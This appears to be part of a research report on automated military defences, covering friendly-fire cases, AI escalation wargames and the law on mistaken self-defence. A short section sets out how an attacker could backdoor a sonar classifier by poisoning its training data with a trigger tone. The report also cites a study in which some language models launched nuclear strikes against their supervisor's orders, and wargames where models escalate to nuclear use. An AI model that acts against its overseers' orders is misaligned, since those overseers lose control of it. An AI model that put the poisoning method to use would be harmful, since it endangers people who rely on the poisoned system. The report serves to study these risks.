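Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American Super Hornet jets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. The first jet's two airmen ejected and survived. The cruiser's other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

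Faulty equipment was partly to blame for USS Gettysburg shooting down a Navy F/A-18. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening and that the ship's friend-or-foe system had failed repeatedly. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Navy later discovered that a software problem affecting friend-or-foe identification extended beyond cruisers. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident.

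Other errors were human. The watch team did not know that the identification system was not working. They believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so they labelled the jets "unknown". After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The investigators found that the ship's captain had enough information to know better, and called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Task & Purpose). The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, weak backup among the crew and a lack of cohesion, but it omits the faulty equipment, which makes human error look like a larger part of the cause than it was.

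Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. All six crew members survived. The first official statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the case who said a piloted Kuwaiti fighter jet probably shot them down. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a report that one jet fired three missiles while Iranian drones were coming in.

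By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated this as fact. The October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) says only that friendly fire destroyed the three aircraft. If the reports are right, a pilot made the mistake, and no automated defence was involved. Kuwait's forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers there the day before. It is not known whether the F-15s had their transponders on.

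In the latest case, too, one aircraft seems to have fired on another, an American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports the military's preliminary finding that another American aircraft had wrongly targeted it. The pilot survived. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, counts at least four American jets lost to friendly fire in the conflict. No published account so far attributes any of those four losses to a machine that fired by itself.

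### Poisoned data, decoys and forged orders

All these errors were accidents. An opponent can also cause a false alarm deliberately, and can choose the moment.

An attacker can cause a false alarm by adding or altering some of the labelled examples on which a classifier is trained, so that it learns a false rule. This is called data poisoning. Suppose a navy trains a program on 100,000 sonar recordings. The attacker adds 200 recordings of harmless ships, mixes a faint tone into each, and labels them "torpedo launch". The program learns to associate the tone with a torpedo launch. It still classifies ordinary recordings correctly, so it passes every test that doesn't include the tone. Months later, during a crisis, the attacker plays the tone underwater near a passing ferry, and the program reports a torpedo launch.

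ARI warns that operators could not notice such corruption during use, because the system works exactly as it was trained to. But the attacker needs access to the training data, which is difficult to get if a navy records and guards its own. That is easier if contractors buy data or start from models that other people have trained. If a whole network uses the poisoned program, every sensor will confirm the false attack.

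Other tricks don't require access to a system's training. In a demonstration ARI describes, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign caused image-recognition software to misidentify it as a speed limit sign. Decoys are an older and simpler method. A cheap drone with a metal reflector can produce the radar echo of a much larger aircraft. Armed forces normally use decoys to make a defender waste missiles, but against a linked system, the same drone might trigger an attack on the drone owner's opponent or on a third country.

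ARI concludes that people must stay in or on the loop because they can recognise such tricks. The stop sign would not fool a driver, but an operator is less likely to recognise a radar decoy because she sees the same echo as the software and has no better evidence. She would need to check it with a camera, a second kind of sensor or a telephone call.

People can also be deceived. Deeks and colleagues mention that states or armed groups could use machine learning to forge a video of a commander ordering an attack or a politician threatening war. A forged order could lead people to start an exchange of fire even if every sensor worked.

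### When somebody else fires the rockets

A third party can also start a fight with a real attack. Suppose state C wants A and B to go to war, so it smuggles a launcher into the orchard, on B's territory, and fires twenty rockets at A's base. A's sensors correctly detect the rockets and trace them to the orchard, and they would satisfy a rule that required two or even ten reports. The only error is the conclusion that B's forces fired, and more sensors of the same kind cannot correct it.

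Counter-fire on the orchard might hit C's team, but a counter-offensive would hit only B's forces. In cyberspace, C does not have to smuggle anything, because it can route its attack through a server in B, much as the power grid's attacker used the hospital's server.

Predictable rules make provocation easier. If C learns that ten rockets bring only interception and twenty bring an offensive, it will fire twenty. B could do the same, sacrificing an old launcher so that A appears to have started the war. A person can also be predictable, but an outsider cannot test a general's reactions as easily as those of a program that responds to small probes every week.

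Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, applies this worry to nuclear weapons. In a catalytic nuclear war, a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power would do this to the United States and the Soviet Union, but it never happened. Johnson argues that it is becoming more plausible because the third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon. It could attack the satellites and radars that warn of missiles, or feed false information to leaders. He adds that people flooded with information fall back on fast, intuitive judgements.

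In 2016, a news website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister believed the report and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious.

The episode shows how easily a senior official can fall for a fabrication, but it is weak evidence that a fabrication could cause a nuclear war. The minister sent a tweet, and there was time for a denial. An attack on an early-warning network would be far more dangerous, but also far harder. Johnson thought in 2021 that such an attack was probably beyond less sophisticated groups, and expected AI to make it easier. AI agents can now break into ordinary networks by themselves, which strengthens his argument about AI, although armed forces usually keep early-warning networks separate from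 the internet.

### Would people have done better?

Whether people can catch a false alarm depends on what they know that the machine does not, and on whether they have time to use it. Petrov had several minutes, a reason to distrust the system and an idea of what a real attack would look like. A Patriot crew with the same freedom might well have spared the Tornado. Iraq was flying no aircraft, which was grounds for doubt, but few people would have thought of that in less than ten seconds.

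On the Vincennes, by contrast, the radar had the right altitude and the crew replaced it with a wrong one. Crowe later suggested a display that showed "ascending" beside the track, which might have helped more than another person in the room. On the Gettysburg, people and equipment both failed, and each failure made the other worse. The pilots over Kuwait and Hormuz seem to have made their mistakes without any automatic firing.

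These cases cannot show whether people or machines err more often, because investigators write reports about shootdowns and seldom about times when an operator correctly held fire or a program correctly rejected a track. By the time of the Gettysburg incident, the Houthis had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times in little over a year, and there is no public record of most of the decisions made in those engagements.

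People have a clearer advantage over automated systems after the first mistake. The Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner that its crew took for an enemy fighter, but no linked system then attacked the airfield at Bandar Abbas because of that mistake. Iranian gunboats were fighting the Vincennes at the time. According to Cox, their superiors ordered them to break off and search for survivors.

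## Experiments on whether automation deters or escalates

Two linked automated systems have not fought each other in any publicly known war, so the evidence on how they would behave is indirect. Researchers have asked members of parliament about an imaginary nuclear threat, watched military teams plan a reply to the loss of a drone, and had language models play the leaders of rival states. Some results suggest that automation could keep states from fighting, while others suggest that it could make a fight worse.

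### Why an automatic threat can be easier to believe

A state deters an attack by convincing a possible attacker that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. Nuclear weapons make the possible loss enormous, but they also make the threat hard to believe. If two states can destroy each other, a leader who carries out a nuclear threat will probably get his own country destroyed. His opponent may expect him to hesitate, and so ignore the threat.

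Strategists compare automatic counter-attack to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, because he can then no longer swerve. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar, because the computer will carry out even a suicidal instruction unless somebody has programmed it not to.

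In a game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel makes the other driver swerve only if he sees it happen and can still steer. If both drivers throw out their wheels, they crash. A government can announce that it has switched on an automatic launch system, but its opponent cannot easily check whether the system has a hidden override.

The threat must also leave the opponent a safe choice. Let *p* be the chance of a nuclear strike if the opponent crosses the line, *q* the chance of a strike if it does not, *H* the harm from a strike and *V* the value of crossing. Backing down is the better choice only when

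(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *V*.

An automatic system can raise *p*, because it does not depend on a leader keeping his nerve. If it is prone to false alarms, it also raises *q*. When both rise by the same amount, the opponent has no more reason to back down than before.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that the United States may need an automatic response to guarantee that it can answer a surprise nuclear attack. Their main concern is how little time there would be to respond. Ballistic missiles already leave only 15 to 30 minutes, and they quote a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes between launch and impact. Stealthy cruise missiles could arrive with even less warning and destroy the communications a president uses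 to give orders. An enemy who expected this to prevent retaliation might be tempted to attack.

Under the proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different kinds of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct it. This goes further than the Soviet Perimeter system, in which people still had to launch the weapons.

Lowther and McGiffin also considered three alternatives. The United States could put missiles on roads and railways so that enough would survive a first strike, but it would have to accept that many Americans might die before it responded. It could attack first when intelligence indicated that an enemy was about to strike, which they considered contrary to American values. Or it could station nuclear weapons closer to its rivals, so that they too had little time to respond and would want to negotiate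 limits. That would fail if one nuclear power refused to take part. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that AI fails often and that a program cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, the way it can learn the board game Go. They did not insist on the automated option, but they renewed their case for it in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024).

They are right that a strike on Washington could kill everyone with the authority to order a response. But retaliation does not have to begin within six minutes. American missile submarines at sea would survive an attack on the mainland, and could still fire hours later if somebody with authority could reach them. More survivable communications and a clear line of succession would help with that problem without letting software decide that an attack is under way. Even an automatic system could wait for nuclear explosions, which are much easier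 to confirm than missiles in flight.

### An automated nuclear threat against Britain

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation for defence. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether it would also help an aggressor. They asked participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In this scenario, President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there.

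In one version, Putin controlled the decision to launch. In the other, Russian AI systems would launch automatically if they detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. The researchers ran the experiment three times.

| | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of parliament, October 2024 |
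|---|---|---|---|
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO attacked | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39 per cent in both versions |
| Support for attacking despite the threat | Lower with automation | Lower, but the difference could be chance | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use by mistake | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

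In the first study, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automatic threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the threat that Putin controlled. Still, between 42 and 47 per cent supported defying the threat in each version. The wording may have contributed to the difference in strong opposition, because the automatic version stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the later studies, since a real system might have an override.

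The first study's results fit the theory less well than they seem to. Participants thought automation raised the risk of a nuclear strike by 12.3 points if NATO attacked and by over 13 points if it did not. In the formula above, *p* and *q* rose by about the same amount, so backing down offered no more protection than it would have without automation. Participants still became more willing to back down. They may have thought Russia would switch the system off once the crisis ended, or they may simply have reacted to the greater overall danger.

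It is also puzzling that members of parliament became less willing to defy the threat when it was automated, because they did not find it more believable, and automation was supposed to work by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure how likely a computer was to carry out the threat and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have expected voters to forgive them for backing down from an unprecedented kind of threat. Each politician also read both versions and could probably guess what the researchers were comparing, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that supports this design.

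There is some evidence that automatic threats work, but much less about why. Participants in the experiment knew for certain that Russia had switched the system on, which gave the threat an advantage it would seldom have in reality. The experiment did not test whether a leader would dare to switch on such a system.

A threat can be credible even if the system behind it is unsafe. In the border network, a report from any one of 20 sensors could trigger a response. The network would detect 99 per cent of real attacks, which would make it a very credible deterrent, but it would also have a 52 per cent chance of a false trigger within a year. Surveys can measure how dangerous a system seems to participants, but not how often it would fire by mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz call automated launch extremely dangerous and do not recommend it. They worry that a government might adopt it because the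 threat works.

The experiments do not show whether the same effect exists for conventional weapons. If it does, a state with an automatic counter-offensive would have a reason to advertise it. The state where the orchard is might then control its rocket crews more strictly. But a third state that wanted to start a war between the two would have more reason to fire from the orchard, because it could predict the counter-offensive and would not be the target.

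### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet. Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether states respond more mildly when they lose a drone rather than a crewed aircraft.

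He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams. Each team played American military planners during a border dispute between two fictional countries. A surface-to-air missile had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. The teams had 30 minutes to write a response plan for their commander.

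All three teams that had lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four that had lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with so few teams, though all seven faced the same scenario. A survey experiment with military officers supported the result.

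All four teams that lost drones responded to the attack. One moved later flights away from the border and recommended public condemnation. Another wanted to threaten sanctions, send fighters to escort the next drones, and warn that it would respond to another attack with force. The other two planned another reconnaissance flight or a show of force near the disputed area. These responses are mild, but several would bring the two sides' forces close together again.

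In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make clashes more frequent but less likely to escalate. Whether drones lead to more wider conflicts overall depends on which effect is larger. If drones triple the number of clashes and make each one a third as likely to become a wider conflict, the number of wider conflicts stays the same. Lin-Greenberg also expects a state to show less restraint if it keeps losing drones.

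These drones had human pilots on the ground, and people planned every response. They showed restraint because they cared whether anyone had died. An automated defence would not make that distinction unless somebody programmed it to treat the loss of a drone differently from the loss of a crewed aircraft. Deeks's two underwater fleets also had no crews aboard, yet their encounter ended in missile fire. The wargames are therefore good evidence that replacing crews with machines can lead people to retaliate less strongly, but they do not show that replacing the commanders would also reduce escalation.

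### RAND's wargame on speed

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a study for the American research institute RAND, examined what happens when machines also make some of the decisions. In its wargame, players commanded forces with many autonomous systems. At one point, systems in autonomous mode used force in a situation that the players had not anticipated and where they did not want force used. The systems' speed had led to inadvertent escalation.

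According to DefenceTalk's summary of the findings, deterrence used to be mostly about people trying to understand each other, but autonomous systems add several more relationships. For example, a commander has to predict what the other side's machines will do, and those machines have to interpret what the commander does.

A single wargame can show one way escalation might happen, but not how often it would. The organisers also decide how imaginary weapons behave, so the escalation partly reflects their assumptions. Wong and colleagues recommended running more wargames and evaluating the potential for escalation from new systems and new ways of using them.

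### Language models as heads of state

Researchers can run far more simulations if language models replace the human players. Armed forces increasingly use these models to summarise information and suggest responses, though the models do not control weapons like Phalanx.

Rivera and colleagues ran an influential early experiment in 2024, using language models that are now several generations old. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its design. One model at a time played eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, and each country chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one not further trained on human ratings of its answers.

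Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that peaceful actions were more common than escalation in these simulations, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. They also describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models, in which some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders and better reasoning did not eliminate the problem.

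Elbaum and Panter tested whether users could reduce escalation without retraining a model. Using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, they repeated the neutral scenario from Rivera's experiment and ran each variant ten times. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
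| None | 6.37 | |
| Less randomness in the model's choices | 3.96 | 38 per cent |
| Almost no randomness | 3.33 | 48 per cent |
| An instruction to balance objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28 per cent |
| An instruction to think about de-escalation before acting | 2.76 | 57 per cent |

The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear attacks, though the ten unmodified runs had included only about six among some 2,500 actions. Tension still rose over the 14 days in every variant, but more slowly.

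Reducing randomness makes the model choose its most probable action more often, and in this simulation that action was usually not an attack. In a scenario where attack was the most probable choice, the same setting could increase escalation. The instruction is a more promising measure, but all eight countries received it, so the experiment did not test what happens when one country's software is told to calm a crisis and its opponent's is not. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but results from one small model are weak evidence for that conclusion.

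### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had more capable models play against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games, and in three of those games a model played against a copy of itself. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then secretly and simultaneously chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

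At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks, and after only 18 per cent of the attacks with tactical weapons. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, and de-escalated only by using less violence.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, it crossed the threshold to tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of games and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 per cent of its games. A safety test without a deadline would have given a badly misleading impression of this model. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

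He also built in accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one. Only the side that made the move was told it was unintended. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games. Accidents twice turned GPT-5.2's choice of a lesser, though still extreme, action into all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose all-out war once without an accident.

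The models' behaviour also depended on their opponents. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. These pairs played different scenarios, so the comparison is imperfect. It still supports the point of Deeks's underwater drone example, that testing one system alone can miss how two systems will behave together.

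Some of the aggression probably came from the game itself. The instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and some told the attacker that the opportunity might not come again. Every game also had a winner. A model that follows such instructions has little reason to make concessions, and it may behave differently when advising a real government. Payne wants researchers to compare simulations with human behaviour before relying on them, and an article in War on the Rocks calls for similar comparisons for AI players in military wargames. In an earlier simulated conflict between the United States and China, which had no nuclear options, language models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

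### Newer results from single decisions

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested models without an opponent. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and some of the wording to make 9,514 questions. Eight models each answered every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

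In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose to do nothing, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro used nuclear weapons more often than any other model, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also chose no escalation more often than any other, in 58 per cent.

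The answers were unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, although only the order of the options changed between runs. An officer who asked such a model once would not know whether it would give the same advice again. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea.

These rates look far lower than Payne's 95 per cent, but the two studies counted different things. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted games in which nuclear use happened at least once. His games lasted almost 16 turns on average, with two decisions in each, or about 30 decisions. If a model uses nuclear weapons in 1.9 per cent of decisions and each decision is independent, the chance that it will do so at least once in 30 decisions is

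1 − 0.981³⁰ ≈ 0.44, or 44 per cent.

Repetition therefore explains much of the gap. The rest may come from the opponents' provocations, the deadlines and the aim of winning. Even a small chance of escalation in each decision matters for a linked defence that makes thousands of them.

### Why the studies point in different directions

The researchers changed different things, and only some of them let two sides react to each other.

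| Study | What the researchers varied | Who chose the response | Did two or more sides interact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and Horowitz | Whether a person or a machine would launch | Members of the public and politicians | No |
| Lin-Greenberg | Whether the lost aircraft had a crew | Teams with military experience | No |
| Wong and colleagues | Nothing systematically | Players and imaginary autonomous systems | Yes |
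| Elbaum and Panter | The model's randomness and instructions | Copies of one small language model | Yes |
| Payne | Models, scenarios and deadlines | Three language models | Yes |
| Jensen and colleagues | Models, countries and wording | Eight language models | No |

Most of the findings are therefore compatible. An automatic threat may discourage a deliberate attack, as in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment, and the same system may start a fight by mistake, as in RAND's wargame. Suppose automation cuts the yearly risk of deliberate attack from 2 to 1 per cent. If an accidental war would be equally bad, the automation is worth having only if it adds less than 1 percentage point of accidental risk. In the earlier sensor example, the network that needed two independent reports had a 0.07 per cent yearly chance of a false trigger, so it could reduce the overall danger. The network that needed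 only one report would greatly increase it.

Payne's simulation comes closest to two linked systems interacting, because software on both sides responded to an unfamiliar opponent and no person could step in. But the models generated written reasoning about a whole crisis, whereas most current defences apply fixed rules to radar tracks. Both sides also moved at the same time in fixed turns, so neither could gain by responding faster. The simulation's built-in accidents resemble unauthorised shots, but it included no false sensor reports of an attack. RAND's wargame dealt more directly with speed, but people played it and its weapons were imaginary.

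None of these studies connected two independently built defence networks, each with its own sensors and firing rules, and ran them against each other at full speed. Allies could run this test in a simulator with their actual software and add false radar tracks, decoys and lost communications.

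## When a state is responsible for its system's mistake

If a state has tested its linked defence against an ally's and the defence later attacks another country by mistake, the state can cite the tests as evidence that it took care. This evidence may not help, because the law is unsettled on whether a use of force is unlawful when it results from an honest mistake. Few scholars have examined this question, and even fewer have considered how it applies to machines that can start the fighting.

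### What a state must show to claim self-defence

Article 51 permits force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, held that an armed attack must be grave in its scale and effects, and distinguished it from a mere frontier incident. The twenty rockets from the orchard could be either. Most states would call them an armed attack if they killed soldiers in their barracks, but many might not if the base's guns shot down every rocket. Software that starts a counter-offensive while the rockets are still in the air does so before anyone knows which of these will happen.

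The legality of a response also depends on whether the attack is over and whether another is foreseeable. Roscini (2026) explains in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* that a state may always act to stop an attack in progress. If the attack is over and no other is foreseeable, a response is lawful only within a reasonable time, after which it becomes a prohibited reprisal. If the attack was part of a wider campaign, the state may act to prevent the next one. The last rocket from the orchard lands after about forty seconds, so a strike on the depot sixty kilometres further back depends on the software's prediction that more attacks will follow, which is a judgement about the other government's plans.

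States and scholars disagree on whether a state may strike before it has suffered any attack. Many accept self-defence against an imminent attack. Roscini would limit this to attacks that are unavoidable and so close that there is no time for any other response. In the earlier example of two drone swarms in a crisis, software that minimised expected harm would strike at a 9 per cent probability of attack. Even if the arithmetic is sound, an attack with that probability is far from unavoidable, so the strike would not meet Roscini's test.

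Customary law also requires the response to be necessary, proportionate and immediate. Interception is clearly necessary, because nothing else will stop a rocket in flight. A strike on the depot is harder to justify, because the defender could first wait to see whether a second salvo comes. To count as immediate, a response must not come so late that it is really a punishment. An automated response will rarely come too late, but, like an automatic hack-back, it leaves no time to find out whether peaceful means would work.

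Proportionality is hardest to satisfy for targets beyond the source of fire. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (Leys, 2020) cites a 2005 judgment on Uganda's invasion of the Congo, in which the ICJ wrote that seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from Uganda's border "would not seem proportionate" to a series of cross-border attacks. Lawyers also measure proportionality in different ways, and a programmer would have to choose between them. Leys compares the force each side used and the damage each suffered, so twenty rockets that did little harm justify little in return. Roscini asks whether the response is justifiable given its defensive purpose, which could permit a larger strike if nothing smaller would end the attacks.

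Leys also writes that if an attack threatens only a drone, and returning fire would endanger people, proportionality may require the drone not to fire back. But the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to international law in cyberspace, assumes that an attack on property alone can be an armed attack.

A state that claims self-defence must also prove the facts behind its claim. According to Leys, this may be impossible for some autonomous weapons. Israel's Harpy drone finds a radar by its emissions and dives into it. If the drone has not transmitted what it detected, the explosion destroys the evidence that could justify the strike.

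### Strict liability or reasonable care

The standard of care is the effort a state must make to avoid a mistake for the mistake not to count as a breach. Under strict liability, a state that counter-attacks when there was no armed attack has broken the law, however much effort it made to avoid the mistake.

The wording of Article 51 supports this reading because it allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", not if a state reasonably believes one has occurred. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, on American attacks on Iranian platforms, the ICJ called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective, leaving no room for any 'measure of discretion'". Leys concludes that a state will normally be responsible if its weapon fires in mistaken self-defence, and finds little precedent for excusing it. CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, part of an online legal guide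 from a NATO-accredited research centre, also cites the judgment for the point that mistaken force can be unlawful. But the United States did not plead an honest mistake in that case, so the judgment does not settle the question.

The rule on countermeasures is another argument for strict liability. A state that takes countermeasures because it wrongly believes another state broke the law is responsible for the error. It would be odd to treat a mistaken missile strike more leniently than a mistaken freeze on a bank account. But the comparison is imperfect, because a government usually has weeks to check its facts before it freezes an account, while a ship's captain may have one minute before deciding whether to fire.

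The same problem arose in 1904, when Russian warships in the North Sea mistook British fishing boats for Japanese torpedo boats and opened fire, killing two men. An international commission found that the firing was not justifiable, and Russia paid compensation. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) treats the commission's approach as absolute liability. But the finding fits a test of reasonableness equally well, because it was far-fetched to fear Japanese torpedo boats on the other side of the world from Japan.

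The international lawyer Marko Milanovic tentatively defends a narrow exception for an "honest and objectively reasonable" mistake. It would cover reactions in which the need for self-defence seems instant and overwhelming and there is no time to deliberate. The Tallinn Manual likewise judges a state by the information it had when it acted. On this view, a state is still responsible if it was negligent or reckless, but not if it took care.

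Although Milanovic was not writing about linked defences, it seems to follow that his exception could protect a gun crew or an automatic gun but not a counter-offensive. A state that let software attack the depot at once gave up time it could have used to deliberate.

A lenient rule could also let both sides shoot at each other lawfully. Suppose A reasonably but wrongly believes that B is attacking, and sinks one of B's ships. If A's strike was lawful, B has suffered a real attack that broke no rule. B is unlikely to accept that it may not defend itself, and if it may, its return fire is lawful too. Strict liability avoids this, and B would not need access to A's secret software to prove its case.

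### What counts as care when a machine decides

A missile-armed drone has no belief that a court could test as it would a captain's account of what he honestly believed. Leys expects this to push courts towards objective standards. Deeks thinks states are most likely to accept a standard of good faith and objective reasonableness, and applies it to the people who built, tested and deployed the system, who may have made their decisions years before the strike.

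Under her version of the standard, a reasonable state trains the system on enough good data and tests it during development and in realistic conditions. It keeps in mind that the system may meet other states' autonomous systems. It makes sure the system uses only necessary and proportionate force, and reviews the weapon's legality.

Deeks would add further checks before deployment. The state would require very high confidence in the system's performance, hire friendly hackers to break into it, and run it against an opposing system built by another team or an ally. She thinks a reasonable state would already do all this. If governments disagree, she proposes a higher "abundance of caution" standard that would make the checks compulsory, because starting a war by mistake would do so much harm and AI systems are still prone to surprising failures. No state has yet accepted this proposal as law.

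The proposal usefully specifies what engineers should do, but a state can comply on paper by running a weak test. An "opposing system" built by the same organisation as the original may share its assumptions, and the proposal does not quantify "very high confidence".

International humanitarian law (IHL) also applies once a state uses force. The standard for individual strikes in military manuals and tribunals is what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information. Some scholars want strict liability for serious violations, but states have not adopted it. *“Mistakes” in War* describes an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a "tragic mistake", but that does not establish whether the officers took reasonable care.

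IHL also requires many states to review new weapons before use. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, parties must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, but the article doesn't specify how sure they must be. According to a SIPRI report, a test might show that a program recognises lawful targets 30, 80 or 100 per cent of the time, and reviewers must decide case by case what is good enough. Neil Davison, a former adviser to the Red Cross, argues for a very demanding threshold for autonomous weapons, because the commander has to judge an attack's legality earlier than with a weapon under direct control.

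### What governments said after the Vincennes

The best-known dispute about mistaken self-defence followed the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the USS Vincennes. In a statement that day, President Reagan called it "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). Eleven days later, Vice-President George Bush defended the ship before the UN Security Council. According to the Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Eight Hundred and Eighteenth Meeting* (1988), he based the claim of self-defence on the captain having been told that a military aircraft was approaching with hostile intentions and had ignored seven warnings. He offered the victims' families voluntary compensation but denied any legal obligation to pay it.

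Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, had argued at the same meeting that American rules violated Article 51 by allowing ships to fire on "hostile" targets before being attacked. He also said that even a genuine mistake would have resulted from an unjustified American presence in the Gulf.

Drawing on Milanovic, Deeks lists Britain, Italy, France, Argentina, Japan, West Germany and Brazil as states that seemed to share the American view of mistakes. Most of their speeches are weak evidence for this. In the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Eight Hundred and Nineteenth Meeting* (1988), the British delegate said that naval forces in the Gulf had a right to self-defence, but that his government was awaiting the investigations. The French delegate said nobody could pass judgement on what seemed to be a tragic error until there had been an inquiry. The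 Italian delegate also spoke of a tragic error and pointed out that the airliner had no hostile intent. Argentina, Japan and West Germany took no clear legal position.

Other governments were much more critical. The Soviet delegate asked how destroying an airliner thousands of kilometres from the United States could be self-defence. China condemned the action, and Yugoslavia said it contravened international law. In *Resolution 616 (1988)*, the UN Security Council expressed deep distress and asked for a full explanation, but did not decide whether the United States had broken the law.

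Lawyers still differ on what the investigations established. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Legal Issues* reports that both the US Navy and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) found the mistake reasonable, but according to RMLNLU Law Review, ICAO never addressed that question.

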